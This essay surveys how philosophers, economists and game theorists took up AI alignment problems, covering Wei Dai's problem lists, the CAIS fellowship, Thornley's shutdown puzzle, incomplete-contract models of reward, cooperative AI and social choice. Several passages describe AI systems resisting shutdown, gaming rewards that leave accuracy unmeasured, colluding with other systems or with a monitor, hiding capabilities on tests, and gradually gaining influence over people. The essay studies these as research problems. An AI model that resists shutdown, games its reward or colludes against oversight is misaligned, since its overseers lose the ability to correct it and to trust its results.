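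The moderator who featured the post liked it, but thought it should say more about each point. One entry reads, in full, "Logical counterfactuals". This means reasoning about what would follow if some fact of logic or mathematics were different, such as the output of a particular program. An AI system has to do something like this when it considers an action that its own code rules out. A philosopher who didn't know the term would have had to look it up before deciding whether to be interested.

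The list did have one immediate effect. Arden Koehler, who had written 80,000 Hours' guide to careers in philosophy, talked to Wei Dai in the same thread, then revised the guide to say more about AI and planned to link to the list. Wei Dai also wanted the guide to mention grants for independent research, because alignment organisations might not hire a philosopher who hadn't done any alignment work. Koehler was reluctant, thinking independent work would rarely be the right choice. So a philosopher persuaded by the list might have found no obvious next step.

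### Six years later

People shared Wei Dai's list with each other. Messinger (2022) put it first in *List of lists of EA-related open philosophy research questions*, and explained that the collection existed because so many people had been asking for or receiving links to such lists. Most of the posts that link to Wei Dai's page are similar collections, reviews of the year's research, or comments on other posts.

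The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025), published in October, analysed how much AI systems gain from additional training by trial and error. Wei Dai replied that it was a very bad sign to see one of the few philosophers worried about AI doing empirical work that many other people could do. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai reported that the list had only led a few philosophers to say that they found it helpful or would think about working on some of the problems.

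Ord gave several explanations. About 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of these problems, and probably wouldn't leave their own subjects if they had. Perhaps 50 philosophers were involved with effective altruism or AI safety. Some of them, including MacAskill, Joe Carlsmith and Ord himself, had worked on topics from the list, but others hadn't seen it or weren't convinced its problems were the best use of their time.

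Ord then added what seems to me the most important explanation, which is that philosophers lacked credible signals that people in AI wanted this work or would use it when deciding how to deploy a system. An author would have to find the right people and persuade them to take the work seriously.

Ord's choices fit this. Ord was splitting research time about evenly between essays on AI scaling and more philosophical work on the long-term future. Ord suspected that the philosophy was generally more important, but it was harder to tell whether it was on the right track, and fewer people wanted it. The scaling essays drew responses, and each response gave Ord an idea for the next essay.

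Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had switched to AI safety full-time, thought the main obstacle was the questions. Many were important, but a person would have to read at least ten papers, and probably many more, to understand even one. A serious answer might take a book. Few people would read it, and its author probably wouldn't be confident in the answer. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and convinced very few colleagues, some of whom had different intuitions that no argument could shift.

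Thornley added that in some areas there are proofs that every possible answer has an unpleasant implication. One such area is population ethics, which compares worlds containing different people. In 2019, for example, a reader asked MacAskill for a favourite view, and MacAskill chose the view that the better world is the one with more total wellbeing. This implies that a world with vast numbers of people in torment can be better than a world of people in bliss, if it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

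Most philosophers did nothing because they didn't know about the list, but that doesn't explain why the 50 or so who were already interested mostly chose other work. Thornley, the clearest case, seriously considered such questions on moving into AI, but decided against them because they were so hard to settle and because AI researchers didn't seem to want the answers. These reasons reinforce each other, since few people will spend ten years on a question they may never settle if nobody wants the answer.

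In the same exchange Wei Dai accepted that many of the problems were very hard and probably weren't the most valuable thing for one person to work on. Wei Dai had tried to list everything relevant, when it still seemed possible to hope that a large share of philosophers would eventually work on AI, with plenty of money and time.

Wei Dai also thought Thornley had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that if AI companies depend on answers nobody can find quickly, alignment is harder than people think, which is a reason to slow down. Michael Dickens, another commenter, made the same point. Wei Dai compared the companies to a team of engineers building a particle collider without any physicists.

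Thornley answered that developers can avoid the problem for now. They should build AI systems that accept correction and have no philosophical views of their own to act on, then use those systems to help with the philosophy. An assistant could lay out every position on a question, the objections to each, and the replies to those objections, whereas human philosophers spend whole careers on a small part of that work.

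Wei Dai doubted that anyone could read the resulting map. If every argument has three replies worth considering, the tenth round alone contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, replies. Someone has to decide which to pursue, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. People might then be tempted to let the AI system decide. This criticism seems right about the map on its own, although a good map would at least stop philosophers from wasting years on positions that somebody has already refuted.

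### Making problems legible

The exchange led Wei Dai to ask for something more modest. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (November 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it clearly enough that they probably won't deploy a system until someone has solved it. They may not notice an illegible problem at all. Instead of having to solve the problems, philosophers could begin by explaining them to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public.

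Wei Dai went further and argued that work on very legible problems may do harm. If leaders delay deployment only until the problems they can see are solved, each solution brings deployment closer while the hidden problems remain.

That argument depends on leaders waiting. Thornley thought there was a big chance that the world would press ahead without solving even the familiar technical problems, in which case making the philosophical problems visible wouldn't slow anybody down. Thornley still thought it worth doing, because it would make people more likely to use future AI systems to work on those problems. Ord called the idea "robustly high value" in a reply in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*.

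Wei Dai's next post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, was another list, which included the need for AI systems that are competent at philosophy, and illegible problems as a problem in their own right. Wei Dai admitted feeling some hopelessness about ever making all of them clear to the people who mattered.

### A fellowship with money behind it

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, tried a different approach and paid philosophers to work on AI safety. According to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, the fellowship was open to doctoral students, postdocs and professors. Fellows learned about current AI safety research, looked for unclear concepts in it, and wrote papers about them. They heard talks by well-known philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan and Lara Buchak, and by machine-learning researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin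 Shah of DeepMind.

The fellowship was small, and its news items list papers, drafts and newspaper articles by about ten philosophers. CAIS credited them with eighteen original papers, on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction) and what might happen if several powerful AI systems existed at once. The fellows also organised workshops and obtained $50,000 for one to bring together philosophers and technical researchers.

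Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave CAIS $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models stand up to inputs designed to fool them), and prizes at a machine-learning conference. The fellowship's share was therefore at most about $80,000 per paper.

The fellows could also publish in philosophy journals. Cameron Kirk-Giannini, one of the philosophers in the programme, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, edited a special issue on AI safety for *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, with a deadline of 1 November 2023. Other papers from the programme went to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* and *Inquiry*. Such papers help a philosopher get a job or a promotion, whereas an answer posted under Wei Dai's list would have counted for very little.

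The fellows' subjects were closer to Ngo's list than to Wei Dai's. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* examined the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, the sort of careful checking Ngo had asked for. Thornley's *There are No Coherence Theorems* addressed the dispute over whether a rational agent must have a utility function. But the fellows may never have read either list, and anyone new to AI safety would soon come across these subjects.

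It's harder to say how much of the work lasted. CAIS's news about the fellowship included a workshop on AI benchmarks that the University of Hong Kong planned for March 2024. Some of the philosophers stayed in the field. Robert Long now runs Eleos AI, a non-profit concerned with the wellbeing of AI systems, and Thornley works on AI safety full-time. But by March 2026 the philosophy news site Daily Nous wasn't sure whether CAIS still employed any philosophers. The fellowship probably passes the three-year test through a few people's later careers rather than as a programme.

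### The shutdown problem

One example of a successful translation began as a draft from the fellowship. Thornley circulated it in October 2023 and published it the following year in *Philosophical Studies* as *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists*. The paper is partly an appeal to decision theorists, as its title suggests, but it also includes theorems.

The puzzle is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. An agent that does nothing meets the first two conditions. An agent that is good at its job has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, since it can't finish the job once it's off. If engineers try to offset this by rewarding it for being shut down, they may give it a reason to get the button pressed.

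Thornley restates this as a question about preferences, and proves three theorems showing that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even at a cost. One of the difficulties has to do with patience. Suppose an agent earns one coin per day for as long as it runs, and values a coin tomorrow at a fraction d of a coin today. All its future coins are together worth

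d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d).

If d is 0.9, the agent would give up to 9 coins today to avoid being switched off, and if d is 0.99, it would give up to 99. Engineers want patient agents because impatient ones are no use for long projects, but a more patient agent will give up more to stay on.

The obvious remedy, making the agent indifferent to the button, is difficult to achieve. Suppose the agent is indifferent between shutting down early with 1 coin and running on to collect 3. It prefers more coins to fewer, so it would rather shut down early with 2 coins than with 1. It must then also prefer shutting down early with 2 coins to running on and collecting 3. The extra coin gives it a reason to want the button pressed, and an extra coin for running on would give it a reason to prevent that.

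That reasoning assumes what decision theorists call completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal in value. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and a musician will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers another £100 a year. Thornley's proposed solution is to build agents with similar gaps in their preferences. They would prefer more coins to fewer when the running time is the same, but have no preference between a short run and a long one.

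The standard objection is that such an agent can be led through a series of trades to something worse than it started with. It could swap 2 coins and an early shutdown for 3 coins and a long run, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for 1 coin and an early shutdown. Thornley had answered this in *There are No Coherence Theorems*. The agent only has to follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

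In 2024 Thornley and four co-authors tested part of the proposal in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where an agent could press a button to delay its own shutdown. The agents received more reward for collecting a large share of the coins available in the time they had chosen, and less for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose between short and long runs more or less at random, as an agent with no preference between the two might.

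The experiment shows that a philosopher's distinction between indifference and a gap in preferences can become a training method that engineers can test. It doesn't show that a highly capable system would leave its off switch alone, because these agents were tiny and were only choosing at random on a grid. The experiment is also relevant to the argument between Ngo and Wei Dai, because an agent with such gaps has no ordinary utility function. If Thornley is right, the problem looked impossible partly because of the textbook definition of a rational agent.

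Unlike most items on the 2019 list, the puzzle has conditions that a solution must meet. Decision theorists can work on it with tools they already use, publish their results, and test by experiment whether a solution works.

### Philosophers at AI companies

In the 2025 exchange, Wei Dai could name only one philosopher working in alignment or closely with alignment researchers, Amanda Askell. Thornley replied that Anthropic had at least a few more. The following March, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) listed four there: Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion. Askell, who co-wrote the 2019 appeal to social scientists, now leads work on the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July the site added Harvey Lederman of the University of Texas, who was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character" while still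 teaching at New York University.

Daily Nous named five philosophers at Google DeepMind, Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas, and thought there were probably others. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin. It also reports that Sam Altman claimed OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. If the claim is accurate, it must mostly refer to brief consultations, because neither Daily Nous nor its readers named any philosopher then working at OpenAI.

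Some of the other work is piecemeal. Samuel Elgin told Daily Nous readers about consulting for AI firms. The work involves giving a model a moral dilemma, challenging the weak points in its answer, and writing a report on how well it reasoned. Elgin is not involved in the programming. A doctoral student in AI ethics wrote that most of the company jobs they came across required hands-on programming, which they had never been taught.

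Universities have begun to prepare students for this market. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, a summary of an article in *The Economist*, describes the university's nine-week summer course in AI for graduate students of ethics and the philosophy of science.

Some academics suspect the companies of ethics-washing, or hiring philosophers to look responsible. According to The Week, Joel Khalili reported in *Wired* that critics see the hiring as a way of "outwardly performing a commitment to AI safety". The hiring also suggests to the public that the models are advanced enough to deserve serious people's attention. Even philosophers who are free to choose their own work ultimately answer to investors, and may find it hard to publish something that hurts their employer.

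Even if philosophers change how the models behave, the worry about independence remains. *The Economist* claimed, and Northeastern University repeats, that models trained in Socratic questioning are less eager to please and readier to pursue the truth. If that holds up, the philosophers' work has a practical effect. But a company can use a philosopher's advice on flattery and ignore the same person's advice on whether to release the model. Arrangements like Lederman's may help a little, since someone with a university post can leave more easily.

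Wei Dai made nearly the opposite complaint, that alignment teams had almost no professional philosophers to turn to and were improvising. Wei Dai wondered whether companies were wary of philosophers because of bioethics, where professional oversight had contributed to bad decisions such as the ban on deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines. Both complaints could be correct, since a company might employ several philosophers to shape how its chatbot talks but none with any say over whether its alignment methods make sense.

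### Did the lists bring them in?

The lists probably did little to bring philosophers into AI companies. Askell was working at OpenAI before Wei Dai or Ngo had posted anything for philosophers, and AI companies had hired philosophers long before anyone called the problem alignment. Former employees told Daily Nous about Cycorp, which spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into a computer as statements of formal logic. It recruited philosophers because they knew logic, and gave them the title "ontological engineer".

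The timing also suggests that the companies' own needs mattered more. In 2019 neither OpenAI nor DeepMind offered the public a chatbot, and Anthropic didn't exist yet. Once such companies released chatbots, somebody had to decide what a chatbot should say to a person asking about abortion or assisted dying, when it should refuse a request, and how frank it should be with someone who wants reassurance. A company that trains its models on written principles also needs people to write them. These are philosophical tasks, but they came with pay and deadlines, and philosophers could see their answers put to use, which Ord had said was missing from the problems on the list.

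The lists may still have had some influence that nobody recorded. In 2019 a philosopher with a doctorate wrote privately to Wei Dai that they hadn't realised their background might be useful for alignment, and asked how to help. Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, had worked on several of the same topics, but that isn't evidence that the lists prompted the work. Only one philosopher in the 2025 exchange described choosing between the list's questions and something else, and that philosopher chose the latter.

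Much of the new work is about AI minds, which the list left out. Long's organisation, Eleos AI, studies whether AI systems can have wellbeing or deserve moral consideration. The philosopher David Chalmers told Daily Nous that Patrick Butlin works on consciousness and agency at Eleos, and that Geoff Keeling works on AI welfare at Google. The closest thing in 2019 was a comment under Wei Dai's post from a reader who most wanted philosophers to work out when people should be sad if AI took over and when they should be happy for it.

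## How did economists and game theorists respond?

Economists have long studied how to get one person to act in another's interests, so alignment researchers could explain their problem to economists more easily than to philosophers. A few economists took up alignment, and computer scientists borrowed economists' models. But most economists who became interested in AI wrote about growth and jobs. Game theorists received more lasting support, mainly to study how AI systems interact.

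### A list for economists

*Alignment problems for economists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed listing parts of the alignment problem that economists could start on immediately. Some economists the author had talked to were enthusiastic about alignment but thought that working on it would put their careers at risk, because they didn't understand the computer science and might not be able to publish in the journals they were used to.

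A suitable problem would be publishable in an economics journal, take much longer to solve than to explain, and need little machine learning. Ideally it wouldn't be specifically about human extinction, so it would be less embarrassing to work on, although the author didn't think this mattered much. It didn't have to be especially important either, since these economists would otherwise do no work on alignment.

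Many of the post's examples came from two branches of economic theory. One is mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. The author wondered whether such rules could get an AI system with the wrong goals to tell the truth. The other is social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, which might help describe an AI system made up of several agents. The author doubted that there were problems that economists could work on without knowing any machine learning, and didn't give the project a high chance of success.

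One commenter replied that the criteria seemed to "conspire" to make any problem that met them fairly unimportant. The worry is reasonable, because if an economist can solve a problem without knowing how AI systems work, the answer may not matter much to the people who build them. But Thornley's later shutdown puzzle for decision theorists met most of the criteria and still led to a training method.

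The comments also pointed to a 2017 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, a good example of what an economist might contribute. Gans considered an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which could build a more powerful system to help. It might decide not to, because it would have the same trouble controlling the new system as people have controlling the original.

The author had no list when the post was published, and the post doesn't seem to have led to a finished one. The closest equivalent is the list of problems in economic theory that UK AISI published in 2025, this time with grants available.

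### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The most developed translation of AI alignment into economists' terms is *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019, first appeared online in April 2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. It compares a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover everything that might happen, and almost no contract does. People who write contracts or reward functions make mistakes, can't foresee every case, and can't measure everything they care about.

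Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two tasks. It spends x hours answering customers quickly, which its employer (the principal) can measure, and y hours getting the answers right, which the principal can't. The work is worth x × y to the principal, because an answer is useless unless it is both correct and delivered.

If the principal rewards only speed, the agent spends all 10 hours on speed and none on accuracy, and the work is worth 10 × 0 = 0. An even split would be worth 5 × 5 = 25.

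The harm may not show up at first. An agent that starts with 2 hours on speed and 8 on accuracy produces work worth 16. As it shifts time from accuracy to speed, the value rises to 25 at 5 hours on each, falls back to 16 at 8 hours on speed, and reaches 0 when all 10 hours go to speed. A principal who checked only the early results would conclude that the reward was working.

Finding a rough way to measure accuracy doesn't necessarily help. If the principal pays a for each hour of speed and b for each hour of accuracy, the agent earns

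a × x + b × y.

If a is even slightly larger than b, the agent earns the most by spending all its time on speed, and if b is larger, by spending it all on accuracy. The work is worth nothing in either case, and the agent is willing to split its time only if the two rates are equal.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed problems of this kind in 1991. They showed, among other things, that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the tasks that are easy to measure. An employee who earns the same either way has no financial reason to neglect the unmeasured task. AI developers can't simply copy this remedy, because a model that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from that reward.

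Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were more interested in a different remedy, modeled on human contracts, which work fairly well despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A contract with a house painter probably doesn't forbid painting over the windows, but any painter knows not to, and a court would side with the customer. They proposed research on AI systems that could fill the gaps in their instructions as people do, which is close to what Kolt and colleagues later wanted from lawyers.

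### What researchers built on it

The first formal follow-up came from two computer scientists, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) examines when optimising a reward that leaves something out is harmful. One example is a system that recommends posts to users, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community wellbeing. The model represents the limits on users' attention and page space by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100.

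The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the system will end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. If the neglected amounts can become negative, as community wellbeing presumably can, the result may be much worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed reward that omits something the principal cares about will eventually leave the principal worse off than before, with no limit to how much worse. This holds however the system optimises the reward. Roughly, the conditions are that gains in one thing eventually require too great a loss in others, and that at least one of the omitted things can get bad enough.

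They also found two ways to avoid this. The system could leave everything its reward doesn't mention unchanged, or people could keep updating the reward as things change. In the customer-service example, a principal who changed the reward after 5 hours would keep the full 25. The theorem shows why people need to keep supervising AI systems, but it doesn't make the supervision easier. The principal would have to notice that accuracy was about to become the bigger problem, and in this example the principal couldn't measure accuracy to begin with.

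Progress after that was slow. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still describes the implications of incomplete contracts for language models as underexplored. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's theory to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield paper mostly conceptual and offers a version that engineers can implement, in which the designer chooses a reward after working out how the model will respond. It took about eight years to get from the comparison with contracts to such a method for language models.

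### Where the comparison with contracts breaks down

An employment contract changes an employee's incentives but not the goals they already had, whereas training changes the model itself. A model rewarded for speed might learn to value speed, or it might learn to give short answers because those were usually quick. Once training is over, the developer can't correct this by offering a different reward, because the model may never have been pursuing the reward. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make a similar point for an audience of economists in *An Economy of AI Agents*, where they argue that AI agents may be optimisers but nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

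Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted several economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, in which they looked for other limits. They were responding to a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence by pursuing goals slightly different from people's. Hanson replied that this was a principal-agent problem with implausibly large agency rents, which are what an agent gets beyond the minimum it would have accepted. Economists' models usually predict modest rents.

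Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the scenario didn't need large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary ones for years, until together they had more influence than people. The model wouldn't cover what they then did with that influence, just as a model of wages doesn't cover an employee who saves up for a gun and shoots the employer.

The models are even less help with sudden accidents, because they nearly always assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In the customer-service example, the principal can't measure accuracy but knows that it exists, whereas an advanced AI system might find an option its designers never thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards an agent for killing everyone. Few economists would bother, because the conclusion would follow so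 directly from the assumptions. The lack of such models is therefore no evidence that the danger is small.

Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists have had little reason to study that case, since they usually think of the principal as a company and the agent as a worker or customer. Most models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which may not be true of a very powerful AI system. Both gaps seriously limit what the existing literature can predict about AI, but they would also make reasonable research topics for an economist, which is what the LessWrong author was looking for.

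### What later appeals asked for

*Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, August 2023) set out a research agenda with two parts. The first, more detailed part covers governance, including when society should ban some kinds of AI development and whether OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to artificial general intelligence is a good idea. The second, on "controllability", introduces economists to the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Siegmann thought economists could contribute by working on conflict between AI systems, the design of prediction markets, and models of cause and effect.

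A better-known agenda gives alignment less space. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list 16 questions, which they discussed at a workshop in March of that year. Eight are about growth, innovation, and income and jobs. Two come under safety and alignment, but only one of them is about what economists can contribute to alignment itself. The other is about how to weigh the economic benefits of AI against its risks.

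Much of the discussion of alignment among economists and game theorists is about companies. They ask how to give AI developers an incentive to consider the rest of society, and how to deal with races in which each company or country benefits from moving first while everyone shares the danger. Economists know this kind of problem well from studying pollution.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its operator wants, from social alignment, which means making sure that this is good for everyone else too. A system that helps a company fix prices is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Economists have more to say about social alignment, because taxes, liability and regulation can change what the operator wants. Those tools are much less useful for direct alignment, since a company that wants a safe model may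 still not know how to train one.

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, a former economist who works on evaluating AI at METR, compares economists' attitude to AI with that of the relatives who laughed at his gloves and masks in March 2020. He wants economists to work out how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, how quickly superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about it. He also asks for careful trials of how much AI helps people with technical work. He regards questions about jobs as secondary, but doesn't ask for alignment theory either.

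Becker thinks it is clearly worth letting colleagues take you for a crank, and he reports that tenured professors at leading departments privately agree about the urgency. The LessWrong author, by contrast, had tried to find problems that wouldn't embarrass anyone. Becker's approach may work for people with tenure, but a doctoral student who still needs a job has more to lose.

The suggestion closest to alignment came from a commenter on Becker's post who claimed to be an AI. The commenter suggested that economists could design tests in which a model has nothing to gain from hiding its abilities.

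The Effective Altruism Forum guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* devotes much more space to alignment. It has sections on misaligned AI, conflict and collusion between AI systems, people's gradual loss of influence, and the concentration of power. One of its open questions is how to write a contract for an agent that might be able to severely harm the principal, a case that standard results rule out by assumption. It takes several questions from UK AISI's list and labels some of the others as AI-generated.

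The guide also warns that research on catastrophes may be hard to publish, because economists like to study trade-offs and extinction leaves nothing to trade off. It suggests that these questions may therefore be neglected and more useful to readers outside universities. Economists had given the LessWrong author a similar warning about journals.

### Growth and jobs came first

Economists seem to have taken up growth and labour much more readily than alignment. Hadfield and Koh say economists have largely treated AI as a tool for production, studying who adopts it and how it affects jobs and output. Hadfield and Koh leave labour markets and growth out of their own chapter because other economists already cover them well. The Effective Altruism Forum guide likewise says much of the literature is about labour. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024), written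 for economists who want to work on the world's most pressing problems, includes AI as one of several applied topics, alongside growth, population and inequality.

None of these sources counts papers. Hadfield and Koh were also trying to interest economists in other questions, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But the guide's description matches theirs, and the balance of questions in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' agenda is consistent with both.

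The likely reason is that a labour economist can treat an AI system as a cheaper machine. If the machine can do a worker's job, standard theory predicts that the worker's wage will fall towards the cost of running the machine. The economist can then study wage data without knowing how the model was trained. An economist who studies alignment has to consider what the machine will do when nobody is checking, and has less data to work with and no obvious journal to publish in.

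Economists' interest in growth and jobs may also have had little to do with alignment researchers' appeals. They had studied automation long before the appeals and would probably have written about chatbots and wages anyway.

Some economic theorists have worked on problems close to alignment. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves slightly faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over until the economy consists only of machines making machines and people consume nothing.

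In a 2025 model by Annie Liang, people send AI "clones" to search for a partner. A clone can look through an unlimited number of other clones, but it represents its owner slightly inaccurately. If enough characteristics matter in a match, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. This is the incomplete contract problem again, because a small error in describing what somebody wants can cancel out the benefit of searching far more candidates. Neither model requires machine learning, so the LessWrong author was probably too pessimistic about economists who didn't know the subject.

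The guide also cites work by Fudenberg and Liang (2025) and by Dworczak and Smolin (2026) on when to use advice from an AI system that may be misaligned. UK AISI's grant fund has since supported two other theorists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. Morris also commented on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, as did the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Jean Tirole. Together with Hadfield's papers from 2018 to 2025, this is enough for economics to pass the three-year test, although only a small share of economists took part.

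### Cooperative AI

In December 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Dafoe and several others followed it in 2021 with an article in *Nature*. They argued that AI researchers had focused on systems that act alone or play games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Most real situations leave room for both sides to gain, and game theorists, economists and psychologists know a good deal about why people often miss those gains.

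AI systems may have ways of cooperating that people lack. Hadfield and Koh describe one that Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004, in which players can read each other's source code. Take the game that divided causal and evidential decision theorists, in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1. Each player submits a program to play on their behalf. One possible program is:

Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, defect.

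If both players submit the program, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This works even if both players are completely selfish and meet only once, when ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

Skill at cooperating can also be harmful. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing programs in simulations have learned to keep prices high without any instruction to collude, and that there is similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. This hurts customers, but it could be much worse if an AI system cooperated with the system monitoring it.

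The appeal led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. Its trustees include Dafoe, Hadfield, Eric Horvitz and Thore Graepel, who all worked on the *Nature* article. The foundation says it wants to support skills that are good for society across many settings, and to be careful with those equally useful for deception or threats.

By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants, worth roughly $3 million in total. The first, $500,000 over four years, helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to study the game theory of advanced AI. Another paid for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams tried to build agents that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. A Stanford project combined psychology and computer science to study how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another.

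Most of the recipients were computer scientists, although several specialise in game theory or mechanism design. The foundation therefore supported the methods of economics more than it recruited economists. It later went outside both fields and gave a grant to Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, to measure how good AI systems are at coercion.

The field's first workshop took place in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has since held seminars, a summer school and a retreat. The foundation also supports doctoral students. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one will study how AI agents coordinate in secret, and another will use reflective equilibrium to look for ways to reach consensus when people delegate decisions to AI.

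In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents, with individual grants of up to $1 million (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*).

Cooperative AI easily meets the three-year standard for sustained work, but it is less certain whether the work has made AI systems safer. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that many of its projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects.

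### Social choice

In 2024 Conitzer and another group of colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should use what social choice theorists know about combining preferences. When raters disagree about a chatbot's answers, developers usually pool the ratings and train one model to predict them. This amounts to choosing a voting rule, whether or not the developers realise it.

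Suppose five raters compare three answers, A, B and C, two at a time. Three raters rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it would win an election against either. But if the developers pool all 15 comparisons, B has seven wins, A six and C two, and a reward model trained on them in the usual way would give B the highest score.

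When most of five raters prefer answer A, but two like it least and nobody ranks answer B last, either answer is defensible. Social choice theorists have worked out which properties each voting rule has and proved that no rule has all the properties people might want. They can show a developer what choosing one rule over another gives up, but they can't say which answer is correct.

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Ariel Procaccia of Harvard $233,264 to study how an AI system could serve a group of people with different preferences. His project compares voting with Nash welfare, a rule that multiplies people's levels of satisfaction together and picks the option with the largest product. If one person exaggerates by doubling all their scores, every product doubles and the choice stays the same. Nobody therefore has to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means more than another's.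 The rule also favours balance, because an option that leaves somebody with nothing scores zero.

The appeal for social choice relied partly on institutions that the earlier appeal had created. Conitzer's laboratory had received the foundation's money since 2021, three years before the social choice paper came out. That paper is still recent, and grants can pay theorists to compare voting rules but can't meet its main request, because only the companies that train the models can decide to use those rules.

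## Did the call for engineers work because there were jobs behind it?

AI companies have also made appeals, and the best known was for software engineers. In November 2021, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, posted *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It offered readers jobs they could apply for the same day and a quick way to tell whether they were good enough. Both probably helped, but Anthropic was going to hire engineers anyway, so it's hard to say how many came because of the post.

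### Why engineers were scarce

Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought it might already have some of the problems that people feared in later systems, though he didn't call it dangerous. Solving those problems in GPT-3 might help to solve them later. Researchers who had only been able to predict what might go wrong could now run experiments.

The experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code per project, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage software that large. A researcher could no longer write a rough prototype and hand it to an engineer to tidy up, because the prototype itself took serious engineering. Jones said Anthropic therefore drew no firm line between researchers and engineers. Some of its engineers spent weeks studying how models improved during training, and one of its purest researchers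 had spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs call one another across a network.

Jones thought many good engineers didn't know this. They expected engineering jobs to be dull, applied for research posts instead, and did badly because the interviewers were testing for something else.

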